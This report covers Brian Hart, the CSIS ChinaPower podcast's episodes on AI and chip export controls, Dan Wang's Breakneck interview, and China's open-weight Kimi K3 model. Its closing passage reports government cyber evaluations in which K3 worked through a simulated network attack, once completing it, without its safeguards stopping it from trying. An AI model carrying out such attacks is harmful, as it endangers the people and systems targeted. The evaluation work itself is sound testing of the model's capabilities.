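# Brian Hart's ChinaPower podcast episodes and interviews on AI and technology competition

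## Brian Hart, the ChinaPower podcast and the record of his interviews

Brian Hart is a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, and second-in-command of its China Power Project, which studies China's power and how Beijing uses it. The project publishes datasets and illustrated features, holds debates among specialists, and produces the ChinaPower podcast, an interview programme about China's rise. Several episodes deal with artificial intelligence, computer chips and American efforts to keep the most advanced chips out of China. Hart co-hosted one of these episodes, a September 2025 conversation with the technology analyst Dan Wang. CSIS does not name him as the interviewer in any of the others.

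*Brian Hart*, his CSIS staff page, lists his research fields as Chinese foreign and security policy, China's military and defence industry, Taiwan's security, US-China relations and Chinese technology policy. Technology comes last, and his recent output fits that order. None of the ten newest items under his name, from May to October 2026, is about AI. They include studies of a Chinese military base in Djibouti, a new aircraft carrier and possible Chinese intelligence sites in Cuba. The closest to a technology piece is a May 2026 podcast episode, outside the ChinaPower series, on gallium, a metal that chipmakers use and whose supply China dominates. Much of this work belongs to Hidden Reach, a CSIS initiative Hart helps to lead, which uses satellite imagery and open-source data to trace less obvious sources of Chinese influence.

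Hart's training is more in China studies than in computing. He has a master's degree in China studies and international economics from Johns Hopkins University and a graduate certificate from the Hopkins-Nanjing Center, the university's joint campus with Nanjing University. Before joining ChinaPower, he did research at the Project 2049 Institute, a think tank on Asian security; Trivium China, a firm that analyses Chinese policy; and the Freeman Chair in China Studies, another CSIS programme.

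CSIS takes no policy positions, and its staff speak for themselves, so an argument about chips by a colleague or a guest can't be taken as Hart's own view. His questions may not reflect his views either, since an interviewer can press a point without believing it.

### Who asks the questions

Bonny Lin, who directs the China Power Project, is the podcast's regular host. CSIS's *ChinaPower*, the main page for the series, names her as host, as CSIS had already done in April 2024. CSIS's *ChinaPower Podcast*, on the project's own site, describes the discussions as hosted by the project's director.

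CSIS also prints names under each episode title, which readers could easily mistake for a list of hosts. It usually lists only Lin when the guest is from outside CSIS, but often adds the names of guests who work there, as it did with Victor Cha for a June 2026 episode on North Korea. Hart is listed with Lin on the 16 February 2024 episode about Hidden Reach, but he and his colleague Matthew Funaiole were the guests.

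The main technology episodes are these:

| Date | Guest | Subject | Interviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between October 2022 and July 2024 | Gregory C. Allen | China's approach to AI | Not named in the show notes |
| 27 February 2025 | Edward Fishman | Economic warfare | Not named in the show notes |
| 27 March 2025 | Jeffrey Ding | US-China competition in AI | Not named in the show notes |
| 4 September 2025 | Dan Wang | China as a builder and engineer | Henrietta Levin and Brian Hart |
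| 20 November 2025 | Elizabeth Economy | Economic strategy and self-reliance | Not named in the show notes |
| 13 February 2026 | William Hannas and Hugh Grant-Chapman | AI in robots and other machines | Not named in the show notes |
| 30 July 2026 | Ngor Luong | Kimi K3 and China's open AI models | Bonny Lin |

CSIS's *China's Quest to Engineer the Future* clearly identifies Hart as a co-host of the Wang episode, alongside Henrietta Levin, a senior fellow with the Freeman Chair. It presents the episode as a joint production with Pekingology, another CSIS podcast. Wang, a research fellow at Stanford University's Hoover History Lab, was there to discuss his book *Breakneck*, about a Chinese state that treats its problems as things to engineer. Hart and Levin shared the questioning, so the label "co-host" does not establish who asked which questions.

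Elsewhere the show notes mostly say that a guest will "join us", without identifying "us". The guest in CSIS's *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (2025) is Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who thinks the spread of a technology through an economy matters more than its invention. The guests in CSIS's *China's Embodied AI* are William Hannas of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and Hugh Grant-Chapman, a CSIS fellow. They discuss embodied AI, which is built into robots, vehicles and other machines that sense and act in the physical world. CSET's *China's Embodied AI* (2026) confirms the date but does not identify the interviewer either. Lin is the most likely interviewer in both, given her standing role, but this is an inference. There is no evidence that Hart conducted either interview.

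Gregory Allen's episode, *China's Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, is undated. Allen was then director of the Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies at CSIS, a post he has since left. He discusses China's response to American chip controls, so the recording must be later than their introduction in October 2022. The episode is also missing from a run of listings that begins in July 2024. CSIS credits the Luong episode, *China's Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Open AI Strategy*, to Lin. Luong is a policy analyst at the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, but she speaks in a personal capacity.

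Three other episodes cover related topics. In one of the older ones, Ryan Fedasiuk discussed the Chinese military's adoption of AI, the subject of a 2021 CSET study he co-wrote. In another, Edward Fishman, a former State Department and Treasury official, drew on his book *Chokepoints*. The summary of the conversation by CSIS's *ChinaPower* defines a chokepoint as an area of the world economy where one state dominates and others have few alternatives. Fishman argues that a state can make an adversary change course by using a chokepoint, or just by threatening to, and he counts export controls as a weapon, along with sanctions and tariffs.

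According to CSIS's notes, Elizabeth Economy's episode covers the Fourth Plenum, a meeting of the Communist Party's leadership, and Beijing's push for technological self-reliance ahead of its next five-year plan. Economy also describes China's growing set of tools for retaliation, including export controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. She had worked on the American side as senior adviser for China at the Commerce Department from 2021 to 2023, when the department wrote the first broad chip controls.

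Hart has mostly appeared on the programme as a security expert, including in two episodes that were not about AI. On 16 January 2025 he and Funaiole were guests again to discuss China's polar ambitions, and Hart explained how Chinese research stations in the Arctic and Antarctic could also serve military and intelligence purposes. In February 2026 the podcast carried a recording of a CSIS event on Xi Jinping's purges of the Chinese military, with Hart among the six participants.

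### The chip controls

Much of the argument in the technology episodes is about US export controls, which ban or require a licence for the sale of certain chips, chipmaking tools and computing services to China. The controls aim to limit Chinese companies' compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI models. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad set in October 2022. It tightened them a year later, after Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had made versions for China that fell just inside the limits. Nvidia responded with the H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20, which halted sales, but by August it had agreed to grant licences in return for 15 percent of the revenue. That December President Trump said he would allow approved Chinese customers to buy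 the H200, a far more powerful chip, with the government taking 25 percent. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing licence applications for chips of that class case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them.

The AI Diffusion Rule, a broader scheme that the Biden administration issued in its last days in January 2025, would have sorted countries into tiers for chip licensing. ("Diffusion" here means the spread of American AI technology abroad, which is not how Ding uses the word.) The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but companies were unsure for another eighteen months which parts still applied. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to what came next, describes the whole period since 2022 as one of expanding controls, "albeit in fits and starts". The H20 and H200 decisions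 don't quite fit that description, because Washington had somewhat loosened its restrictions on sales of individual chips.

It has moved the other way on rented computing. A rule about shipping chips to China does not by itself stop a Chinese company from renting time on the same chips in, say, a Malaysian data centre. In its November 2026 announcement, BIS (2026) gives this as the reason for a new rule, which took effect on 19 November. As Morrison Foerster explain, a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide "significant" compute to Chinese companies. A customer counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing firm is included. The rule treats customers from Macau, or from any other country under a US arms embargo, the same way.

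The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores a little under 16,000, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Leading developers train their models on tens of thousands of chips or more, and a training run on that scale for a Chinese customer would far exceed it. BIS adds together data centres that share resources over a network, so splitting the work between buildings does not avoid the threshold. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

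The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, on the ground that buyers there might pass them on. It exempts qualifying American-owned customers and formally abolishes most of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027, so the threshold may change.

How firmly the government will apply all this is less certain. Allen now has his own programme, The AI Power Podcast. In its first interview, he and the former White House official Chris McGuire discussed Commerce Department guidance which revealed that the department had not been enforcing its controls on chip sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. At CSIS, Kevin Kurland, not Hart, wrote about the new rule in the week it appeared. *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) discusses what the rule means for industry and for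 competition with China.

### Open-weight models

The Luong episode is about finished AI models, which travel much more easily than the hardware that chip controls govern. A language model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, the developer's computers adjust these numbers repeatedly until the model predicts text well. Most of the leading American companies keep the files for their best models private and sell access over the internet, which lets them refuse a customer or cut one off.

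The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file instead. Anyone can then download it, run it on their own machines and adapt it with further training, and the developer cannot take it back. Such a model is less open than the phrase "open source" suggests, since a company can release its weights while keeping its training data and much of its code private.

Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI, prompted the episode. Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) gave its size as 2.7 trillion parameters, which made it the largest open-weight language model available when it came out in July 2026. Moonshot described its performance as competitive with Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic that was then the most advanced in wide use.

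A model of that size is free to copy but expensive to run. At one byte per parameter, the file takes up 2.7 terabytes. An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a user would need about twenty of them just to hold the model. Three days after unveiling K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing power, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the weights can partly relieve such a shortage, since other companies can run the model on chips that Moonshot does not have to buy.

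## The September 2025 interview with Dan Wang

Dan Wang moved to Hong Kong in 2017 and spent six years there and in mainland China as a technology analyst for Gavekal Dragonomics, an economic research firm. He told Hart and Levin that he got the idea to move at a lunch in New York the year before, when Arthur Kroeber, now the firm's head of research, described Made in China 2025, a government plan for industries such as electric-car batteries, memory chips and high-voltage power lines. Wang was working in Silicon Valley and thought the plan sounded more exciting than the cryptocurrencies and online platforms people were building there.

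A machine-made transcript of the CSIS episode doesn't distinguish between the two hosts or name them, and CSIS's episode page has no transcript. Only two passages are certainly Hart's, because the speaker thanks Levin by name: a short welcome to Wang, and a sign-off in which Hart mentions having listened to *Breakneck* as an audiobook. The technology questions come together midway through the conversation, so a single host may have asked them all. It is reasonable to guess that this was Hart, but the transcript doesn't confirm it.

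### Engineers and lawyers

Wang argues that China is an "engineering state", whose government treats both physical and social problems as engineering problems. He calls the United States a "lawyerly society", with an elite made up mostly of lawyers who are good at stopping things. In *Empire of Engineers*, an extract adapted from the book, Wang (2025) points out that in 2002 all nine members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top body, had trained as engineers. Since 1980 China has built highways twice the length of the American system and a high-speed rail network twenty times the size of Japan's. Wang thinks China's leaders also treat people as quantities to adjust, and blames this for the one-child policy and the zero-COVID lockdowns, which took up much of the episode's second half.

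The hosts focused on China, the subject of both podcasts, and returned to the American side of the comparison only at the end, when they asked what advice Wang would give the two countries' leaders. He wanted the United States to become 20 percent more engineering-minded and China 50 percent more lawyerly, so that Chinese people could protect their businesses, writing and homes from the state.

They came closest to challenging the thesis when they asked how Marxist ideology fits into a government of problem-solvers. Wang replied that engineers who do become ideological can be extreme about it. Reviewers have challenged the thesis more strongly. Wu (2025), in *Engineers, Lawyers, and the Costs of ‘Building’*, finds the contrast between engineers and lawyers too simple and cites a count by the China analyst Jonathon Sine, in which engineers made up 70 percent of the Politburo in 2002, 20 percent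 in 2017 and 33 percent in 2022. If engineers in high office explained the building, it should have slowed as they left, yet China built much of its high-speed rail network between 2002 and 2017. The thesis could still hold if an engineering outlook has become part of how the party works, whoever is in charge, but then the leaders' degrees are not much evidence for it.

Wu also doubts that Xi Jinping counts as an engineer, because Xi attended Tsinghua University during the Cultural Revolution, when academic standards had collapsed, and his highest degree is in Marxist theory. Wang accepted in an interview with Jordan Schneider on the ChinaTalk podcast that one can question whether Xi is really an engineer. In his annual newsletter, *2025 letter*, Wang (2025) counts Sine among his "smart critics" for supplying the data, and does not dispute the numbers.

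Wang was less generous to the law professors Curtis Milhaupt and Angela Zhang. In their Project Syndicate article *Lawless State Capitalism Is No Answer to China’s Rise* (2025), they call the choice between engineers and lawyers a false one, because law is a crucial feature of American capitalism. They add that Americans had the same worry about Japan forty years ago. Wang replied that they wrote as if he were advocating lawless state capitalism, and he suspected they had not read the book. What he told Hart and Levin about China's need for lawyers supports his objection that they misrepresented his position, but his reply doesn't answer their argument about the American economy.

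### Building without profit

The first technology question came from a discussion of what the hosts called the party's monumentalism. Wang had said that Chinese cities look best from the air and often neglect small things, like the public toilets that dispense paper only after a face scan. The hosts remarked that building on this scale is very expensive, and asked whether China could afford it in the long run and whether it would become a disadvantage against the United States, where companies watch their profits closely. They mentioned Chinese scholars who now think the high-speed rail system may be overbuilt. The question presupposes that the two countries are in a long competition, and treats profitability as a likely American strength.

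Wang agreed about the debts. By some estimates, many local governments spend more of their revenue on servicing debt than on anything else. Guizhou, China's fourth-poorest province, has about 11 airports and 45 of the world's tallest bridges, and many of the bridges cannot repay their bonds. But he argued that spare capacity helps in a crisis. Chinese cities under lockdown in 2020 had almost no shortages, he said, while Americans ran out of protective equipment and some groceries. Overstaffed state-owned firms are less profitable, but they keep workers' skills in use. The hosts later pointed out that residents of Shanghai had gone hungry in 2022, and Wang acknowledged that the neighbourhood committees told to deliver food had not prepared.

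The hosts had asked about decades of competition, which Wang's newsletter addresses more directly than these points about emergencies do. He doubts that debt or an ageing population will stop China's technological progress, because companies can make breakthroughs even in a struggling economy, especially if the state keeps funding them. His favourite example is Xiaomi, a phone maker that promised in 2021 to build an electric car and was delivering one within four years. Apple spent ten years and $10 billion studying the idea before giving up. Xiaomi's market value was still only about half that of AppLovin, a mobile advertising company, which Wang takes as a sign that market value measures the wrong thing.

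Guo and Xu (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution*. They think a vicious cycle of weak demand, overcapacity and persistent deflation will keep China from leading an industrial revolution based on AI. Much depends on who pays for the next round of research. Companies that fund it from their own profits will struggle if prices keep falling, while companies with state backing can carry on for as long as the state is willing and able to pay. Xiaomi's car is good evidence that Chinese firms can make impressive products in a weak economy, but it doesn't show how long the state could afford to support a whole economy of firms with thin profits.

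### Process knowledge and basic science

The hosts then asked Wang to explain "process knowledge" and how it had been pivotal to China's technological progress. Because they asked how it had been pivotal rather than whether it had, Wang had to explain the idea more than defend it.

Wang divides technology into three parts, using a kitchen as an analogy. The first is equipment, such as the stove and pans. The second is written instructions, such as recipes or, in industry, patents and blueprints. The third, which he considers the most important, is process knowledge, the practical experience people need to use the other two. Without it, someone with an excellent kitchen and recipe may still be unable to make breakfast.

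Nobody can fully write this knowledge down, so it survives only while people keep working. Wang illustrates how he thinks skills spread with a hypothetical woman in Shenzhen who assembles Apple phones in her first year, moves to Huawei phones in her second, and starts an electric-car battery company in her third. Each employer trains workers whom the next one can hire, and some of them start firms in new industries. Wang calls the result "communities of engineering practice". He said that American ones had withered as manufacturing employment fell, by about a million jobs since 2008 and by more since its peak in the 1970s. China has more than a hundred million manufacturing workers, about eight times as many as the United States, according to passages from *Breakneck* quoted on the economics website Econlib.

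The idea is plausible but hard to test, because knowledge that nobody can write down is also hard to measure. The number of workers is only a rough proxy. Wang's newsletter also compares output per worker, with a Tesla employee producing about 47 cars a year in China and 20 in California. But he attributes much of that gap to automation, so it is weak evidence for the effect of experience alone. If the idea is correct, it limits what export controls can do, because they can keep machines and designs out of China but cannot remove what Chinese workers already know.

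The hosts then asked about basic science, where they said China had historically trailed the United States. They wanted to know whether China's heavy spending on research would close the gap, and whether success might lead it to pay less attention to process knowledge. The second question assumes that basic science and process knowledge compete for money or attention, or that a country moves on from manufacturing as it gets better at science.

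Wang expected China to become much stronger in basic science and rejected the trade-off as "a false choice". He said China was producing little groundbreaking research when he arrived in 2017. American universities still have a decisive edge in the most highly cited work, but he thought Chinese researchers were already ahead in materials science, chemistry and parts of computer science and mathematics. In his view, better science helps firms make better products, and the reverse is also true. He was less sure that the United States was making a similar effort to fix its weakness in manufacturing.

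Wang explains the reasoning behind this in his newsletter. He wants to drop the distinction between "innovation", which Western elites regard as their own speciality, and "scaling", which they concede to China. People who make a product every day notice ways to improve it, so a country that gives up production also loses a source of new ideas. Bell Labs in the United States invented the first solar cell, but the industry moved to Germany and then to China. This shows that a country can invent a technology and still lose the industry, but it is weaker evidence that a manufacturing power will become a scientific one. For that claim, Wang relies mainly on China's recent research record.

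### Entrepreneurs and DeepSeek

The hosts quoted a line from *Breakneck* about Xi's contempt for the virtual economy, "preferring his industry heavy and his output hard", and asked how China had nonetheless come to have what might be the world's most innovative e-commerce. This is puzzling only if the party's preferences usually decide which industries succeed.

Wang said that the Chinese state is strong but so are Chinese entrepreneurs, and that some may have thrived because the government left them alone. He called the record of state industrial policy "decidedly mixed". His main example was electric cars, where the leading producer is BYD, an entrepreneurial company rather than a state-owned carmaker. Sisson (2026), in a review of *Breakneck*, draws a similar lesson from the whole book, which she reads as a study of how little a government can control, whether it is run by engineers or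 lawyers.

BYD is an awkward example, however, because the hosts had asked about an industry that the party does not favour, and it does favour electric cars. Their batteries were among the Made in China 2025 projects that first drew Wang to the country. BYD's success shows that a private firm can beat state-owned ones, but not that it can succeed without state support. Wang said almost nothing about e-commerce itself. In *Empire of Engineers* he writes that when Xi turned on consumer technology companies around 2021, new regulations erased a trillion dollars of their market value within months. The leadership wanted to redirect the country towards chips and aviation, and took years to understand how badly it had frightened investors. The preference for industry persists. *Beijing is talking about the real economy again* (chinapolicy, 2026) reports that the party's main theoretical journal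 gave much of an issue in May 2026 to the "real economy", including a compilation of Xi's remarks on it.

Wang brought up AI in this answer. He described DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose R1 model had caused a sensation in January 2025, as another success that the state had not planned. Its owner was a hedge fund in Hangzhou, some distance from Beijing and out of political favour there. He said the state had mostly followed DeepSeek's lead and tried to get close to it afterwards.

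The lab's history largely supports this. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* traces the lab to High-Flyer, a fund that Liang Wenfeng co-founded in 2015 to trade using machine learning. High-Flyer also did high-frequency trading, which is politically controversial in China and was illegal there for a time. Liang has said the fund owned 100 graphics processors (the chips used for AI) in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019. By mid-2022, according to Financial Times reporting that CSIS cites, it had more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s, then the most advanced AI chips in the world, and had spent about $180 million on two data centres. Only four other Chinese companies had that many A100s, all of them large technology firms. When Liang founded DeepSeek in 2023, High-Flyer supplied its computing power and research budget.

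DeepSeek's funding and direction seem to have been private. The state's main contribution may have been education, since DeepSeek's technical staff appear to have studied almost entirely in China, where the leading universities are public. Official attention came later, as Wang said. Liang was among the executives who met Xi on 17 February 2025, four weeks after R1 came out.

Wang did not mention how much DeepSeek owed to American hardware. High-Flyer bought its A100s before the October 2022 controls barred their sale to China. DeepSeek says it trained V3, the model it released a month before R1, on the H800, a chip Nvidia made for China before Washington tightened its rules. The training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly $5.6 million at two dollars an hour. That figure, which made DeepSeek look extraordinarily cheap, excludes earlier research and the cost of buying the machines.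 SemiAnalysis, a chip consultancy, estimated the total spent on servers at $1.63 billion. DeepSeek may have had little help from Beijing, but it had plenty of computing power, thanks partly to early purchases and a gap in the American rules.

### Completionism and the chip problem

The last technology question was about "completionism", the worldview Wang ascribes to Xi. Wang explained the term by citing a Chinese industry minister's boast that the country makes something in every category of goods in the United Nations' statistics. He thinks Xi wants China to need as little as possible from abroad, as the Qing dynasty imagined it did when it called itself the celestial empire. He said China must first break the American "stranglehold" on semiconductors and the Western one on aviation, and end other dependencies in fields such as biotechnology.

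That was as close as the conversation came to export controls. Apart from small talk about high school, the hosts asked twelve questions. Five were about technology, and the rest covered how Wang came to the subject, monumental building, fertility policy, zero-COVID (twice), ideology and advice for the two governments. None was about AI models or export controls, and the hosts didn't follow up when Wang mentioned DeepSeek and chips. They may have been short of time, or keeping to the book's topics.

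Chips are also where completionism has the furthest to go. Wang's newsletter names semiconductors and aviation as the two fields where China is still substantially behind. According to CSIS, Huawei's founder Ren Zhengfei said at the February 2025 meeting with Xi that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that aimed to make China over 70 percent self-sufficient across the chip supply chain by 2028. Ren had good reason to sound confident in front of Xi, but even this target would leave China well short of full self-sufficiency.

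Wang's newsletter also discusses whether the controls make sense, which nobody asked him in September. He links them to a belief, common in Silicon Valley, that the first country to build an AI far more capable than people will gain a decisive and lasting advantage. If so, it hardly matters whether the controls push Chinese firms to invent their own chips, because the competition will be decided within years. Wang doubts this. He wrote that Chinese models were behind American ones, but not by years, and that Chinese labs would probably follow closely if an American lab built such an AI. He expects the competition to last for decades, which would give Chinese chipmakers much longer to replace what they cannot buy.

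## Export controls and Chinese AI models: the podcast's guests and Hart's own comments

Four other ChinaPower episodes dealt with export controls and Chinese AI more directly than Wang's did. CSIS's summaries give the guests' arguments but not the interviewer's questions, and no source shows that Hart asked any of those questions.

### Gregory Allen on compute and chipmaking

Gregory Allen discussed how China thinks about AI and is competing with the United States. He spoke some time between October 2022 and July 2024, before the release of DeepSeek's R1, the Trump administration's decisions on the H20 and H200 chips, and the new rule on rented computing.

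According to CSIS, he went through the steps of the AI "value chain", some of which need far more computing than others. The developer of a language model usually collects and cleans text, trains a base model on it, refines that model with further training and then runs it for users. Training the base model is usually the largest single job. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data, while running the model takes about two for each token it reads or writes. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) puts the training data of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at 36 trillion tokens. By that rule, training it would have taken as much computing as handling about 108 trillion tokens for users, roughly the length of 800 million novels.

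A developer has to do that training within months, on thousands of chips linked together, but can serve users from many smaller data centres. Chip controls therefore hinder training more than serving, although serving a popular model may eventually take more computing than training it did.

Allen said China had responded to the controls by acquiring foreign technology and evading the restrictions, among other measures. He considered chipmaking equipment central to AI and said China did not yet have that capability. This is a more lasting weakness than a shortage of chips, because smugglers can bring in only a limited number, while a country with its own advanced chipmaking machines could keep producing chips. Allen also said the Chinese military regards AI as a foundation of both economic and military power.

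Evasion has since become a bigger political issue. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed. Megaspeed also rents computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia. The November rule now requires overseas data centres with Chinese customers to identify the end users. China's weakness in chipmaking, which Wang also acknowledged, has changed less.

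The progress of Chinese models since Allen spoke is the best reason to doubt that hardware matters as much as he thought. Fortune reported that Yutong Zhang, the president of Moonshot AI, told the World Economic Forum in 2026 that her company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" and had concentrated on research and efficiency instead. But more efficient methods also help competitors with more chips. Chinese labs have managed with fewer American chips than many people expected, but they still use them, Moonshot included. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the launch post for its July model, mentions tests on Nvidia's H20.

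### Jeffrey Ding on diffusion

Jeffrey Ding appeared in March 2025, two months after R1 had prompted a debate about whether China was catching up. He argues that technological leadership depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology from leading firms through the whole economy. He thinks people often assume instead that it belongs to the country that makes the next breakthrough. A technology like electricity does little for growth until ordinary companies in many industries use it, and to use it they need many people who can adapt it to their work.

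Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025) explains that his book supports this with historical cases from Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan. In the late nineteenth century, for instance, Germany led in chemical science, but the United States pulled ahead economically by spreading machine-based manufacturing more widely.

Ding believes the United States is better placed to spread AI because more of its training institutions meet a baseline of quality. He thinks China favours innovation and neglects broad technical education. He therefore advised Washington to focus on "running fast" rather than restricting China's access to technology. According to CSIS, he wanted more places to train AI engineers, partnerships between government and business, and help for smaller companies.

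Some of the adoption figures support him. Luong cites a Microsoft estimate that 28.3 percent of Americans and 16.3 percent of people in China were using AI in the second half of 2025, though Microsoft's data on China were less complete. But his description of the Chinese government as overlooking diffusion is now out of date. Five months after the episode, China's State Council launched its "AI+ Initiative", which organised the country's AI policy around widespread adoption, though China may still lack the engineers to carry it out.

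Supporters of export controls can reply that computing is the largest American advantage and the easiest to protect. Algorithms spread through published papers and open models, and China trains many excellent researchers of its own, but computing requires physical chips, whose export can be restricted. According to Luong's figures for 2025, the American company xAI trained Grok 4 with about 33 times as much computing as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max. Four American companies invested at least $350 billion in AI, against less than $40 billion for China's major cloud providers, although another estimate puts Chinese spending at $98 billion. A shortage of chips should slow the spread of AI in China as well as the training of new models, because running models for the companies that adopt them also takes computing.

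Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* agrees with Ding about the controls. It puts the gap between the two countries' best models at two or three months, down from 12 to 14, and notes that the gap narrowed while Washington was tightening its rules. However, Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found before K3 came out that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. A shrinking gap also doesn't show that the controls failed, since it might have shrunk faster without them.

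Running fast and restricting China are also more compatible than Ding's advice implies. Washington can train more engineers without selling China any chips. The two aims conflict mainly where controls deprive American companies of sales that would have funded research, or push Chinese customers towards Huawei. Ding's theory gives good reasons to care about training and adoption, but it doesn't show that these harms outweigh the benefit of slowing a competitor.

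### Hannas and Grant-Chapman on embodied AI

Ding describes AI as a technology that leading firms invent and everyone else then adopts. Many Chinese researchers think that using AI in factories, vehicles and homes could itself produce the next breakthrough. In February 2026, William Hannas and Hugh Grant-Chapman discussed why these researchers see embodied AI as a path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. They drew on a CSIS report about Chinese robotics and on *China's Embodied AI*, which Hannas and colleagues published at CSET in December 2025.

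The argument starts with language models' training data, which consist of text, images and recordings, all people's imperfect descriptions of the world. A model can learn how the word "heavy" relates to other words without lifting anything. A robot that drops a box, by contrast, gets direct physical feedback, and its supply of new experience is practically unlimited. Robots can also share what they learn. Hannas and colleagues imagine mobile robots on an assembly line that exchange data as they build a sports car, then an SUV, then a light truck. Better robots can handle more kinds of work, which gives them more varied data to learn from.

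Much of the report's evidence comes from official plans. Beijing's city government included embodied intelligence in its measures on general AI in May 2023. The premier's annual work report mentioned it for the first time in March 2025, and the party's Fourth Plenum made it a priority that October. A Beijing plan for 2025 to 2027 calls for about 10,000 robots and an industry worth 100 billion yuan ($13.8 billion). China has commercial reasons to want a robot industry, so most of this would make sense even if nobody in government cared about AGI. A national guide to grading embodied systems, issued in October 2024, is stronger evidence of official interest in AGI because its highest grade is AGI.

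The report also quotes more than a dozen prominent Chinese scientists. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences calls embodied intelligence "the only way for the sustainable development of artificial intelligence". Others see more than one path. Huang Tiejun, who founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, names three paths to AGI: large models trained on big data, embodied models and emulation of the brain. The quotations show that the idea has eminent supporters, but not how many Chinese researchers disagree with it. The report's count of academic papers on the subject rises steeply in 2025 from a low base. Tsinghua University, the most productive institution, published 43 between January 2022 and September 2025.

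It is unclear whether the researchers are right. The report lists limited reasoning among the weaknesses of language models, but the models have since become much better at reasoning without having bodies. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*, some American models now score close to 90 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems. This makes a general limit on what models can learn from text and images less likely, though it doesn't show that they understand physical objects. Hannas and colleagues themselves write that embodiment "will not lead automatically to AGI", that much of the research may just produce more useful robots, and that it is hard to tell how well Chinese systems trained in simulation work in the real world.

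Embodied AI does not completely free China from American chip controls either. Pu Muming, a leading neuroscientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, expects language models to serve as robots' brains. If he is right, China will still need enough computing power to train good language models, however much data its robots collect.

### Ngor Luong on Kimi K3 and the two loops

Bonny Lin's interview with Ngor Luong appeared on 30 July 2026, three days after Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3. Lin and Luong discussed the model's rapid rise and what China's open approach to AI means for competition with the United States.

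Moonshot gives K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, slightly more than the 2.7 trillion Fortune reported. The model has a "mixture of experts" design, which divides much of the network into 896 parts and uses only 16 of them for any one token. Yicai's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that about 104 billion parameters are active at a time, less than 4 percent of the total. Each token therefore takes much less computation than the model's size suggests, but the operator still has to keep all the parameters in memory. Moonshot compresses most of them to about half a byte each, so roughly ten H200 chips could hold the file, half as many as it would take at one byte per parameter. It recommends at least 64 chips to run the model efficiently.

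Moonshot's claims are more qualified than Fortune's account of them. In its launch post, Moonshot calls K3 competitive with Anthropic's Fable 5 at one task, speeding up the low-level software that runs on AI chips, but says K3 trails both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol in overall performance.

K3's results in outside tests were uneven. The Decoder reports that it came first in a ranking of front-end coding, which means building the visible part of websites and apps, but did poorly in advanced mathematics. In their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, the British and American government testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI (2026), found it well behind the best American models on hacking tasks but ahead of GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model in this field.

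| Test | Kimi K3 | American models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-end coding, rated by users | 1,679 | 1,631 (Fable 5) | The Decoder |
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | About 39% | Close to 90% for some | The Decoder |
| Software flaws exploited to run any code the attacker chose | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41, average of the best | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 on average | Step 28.5, average of the best | UK AISI and CAISI |

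These results don't support Axios' headline, *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). *On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a more cautious estimate that K3 is at least four months behind the best closed models and probably six. The hacking results are worrying because K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts and its safeguards did not stop it from trying, although the simulated network had no active defenders.

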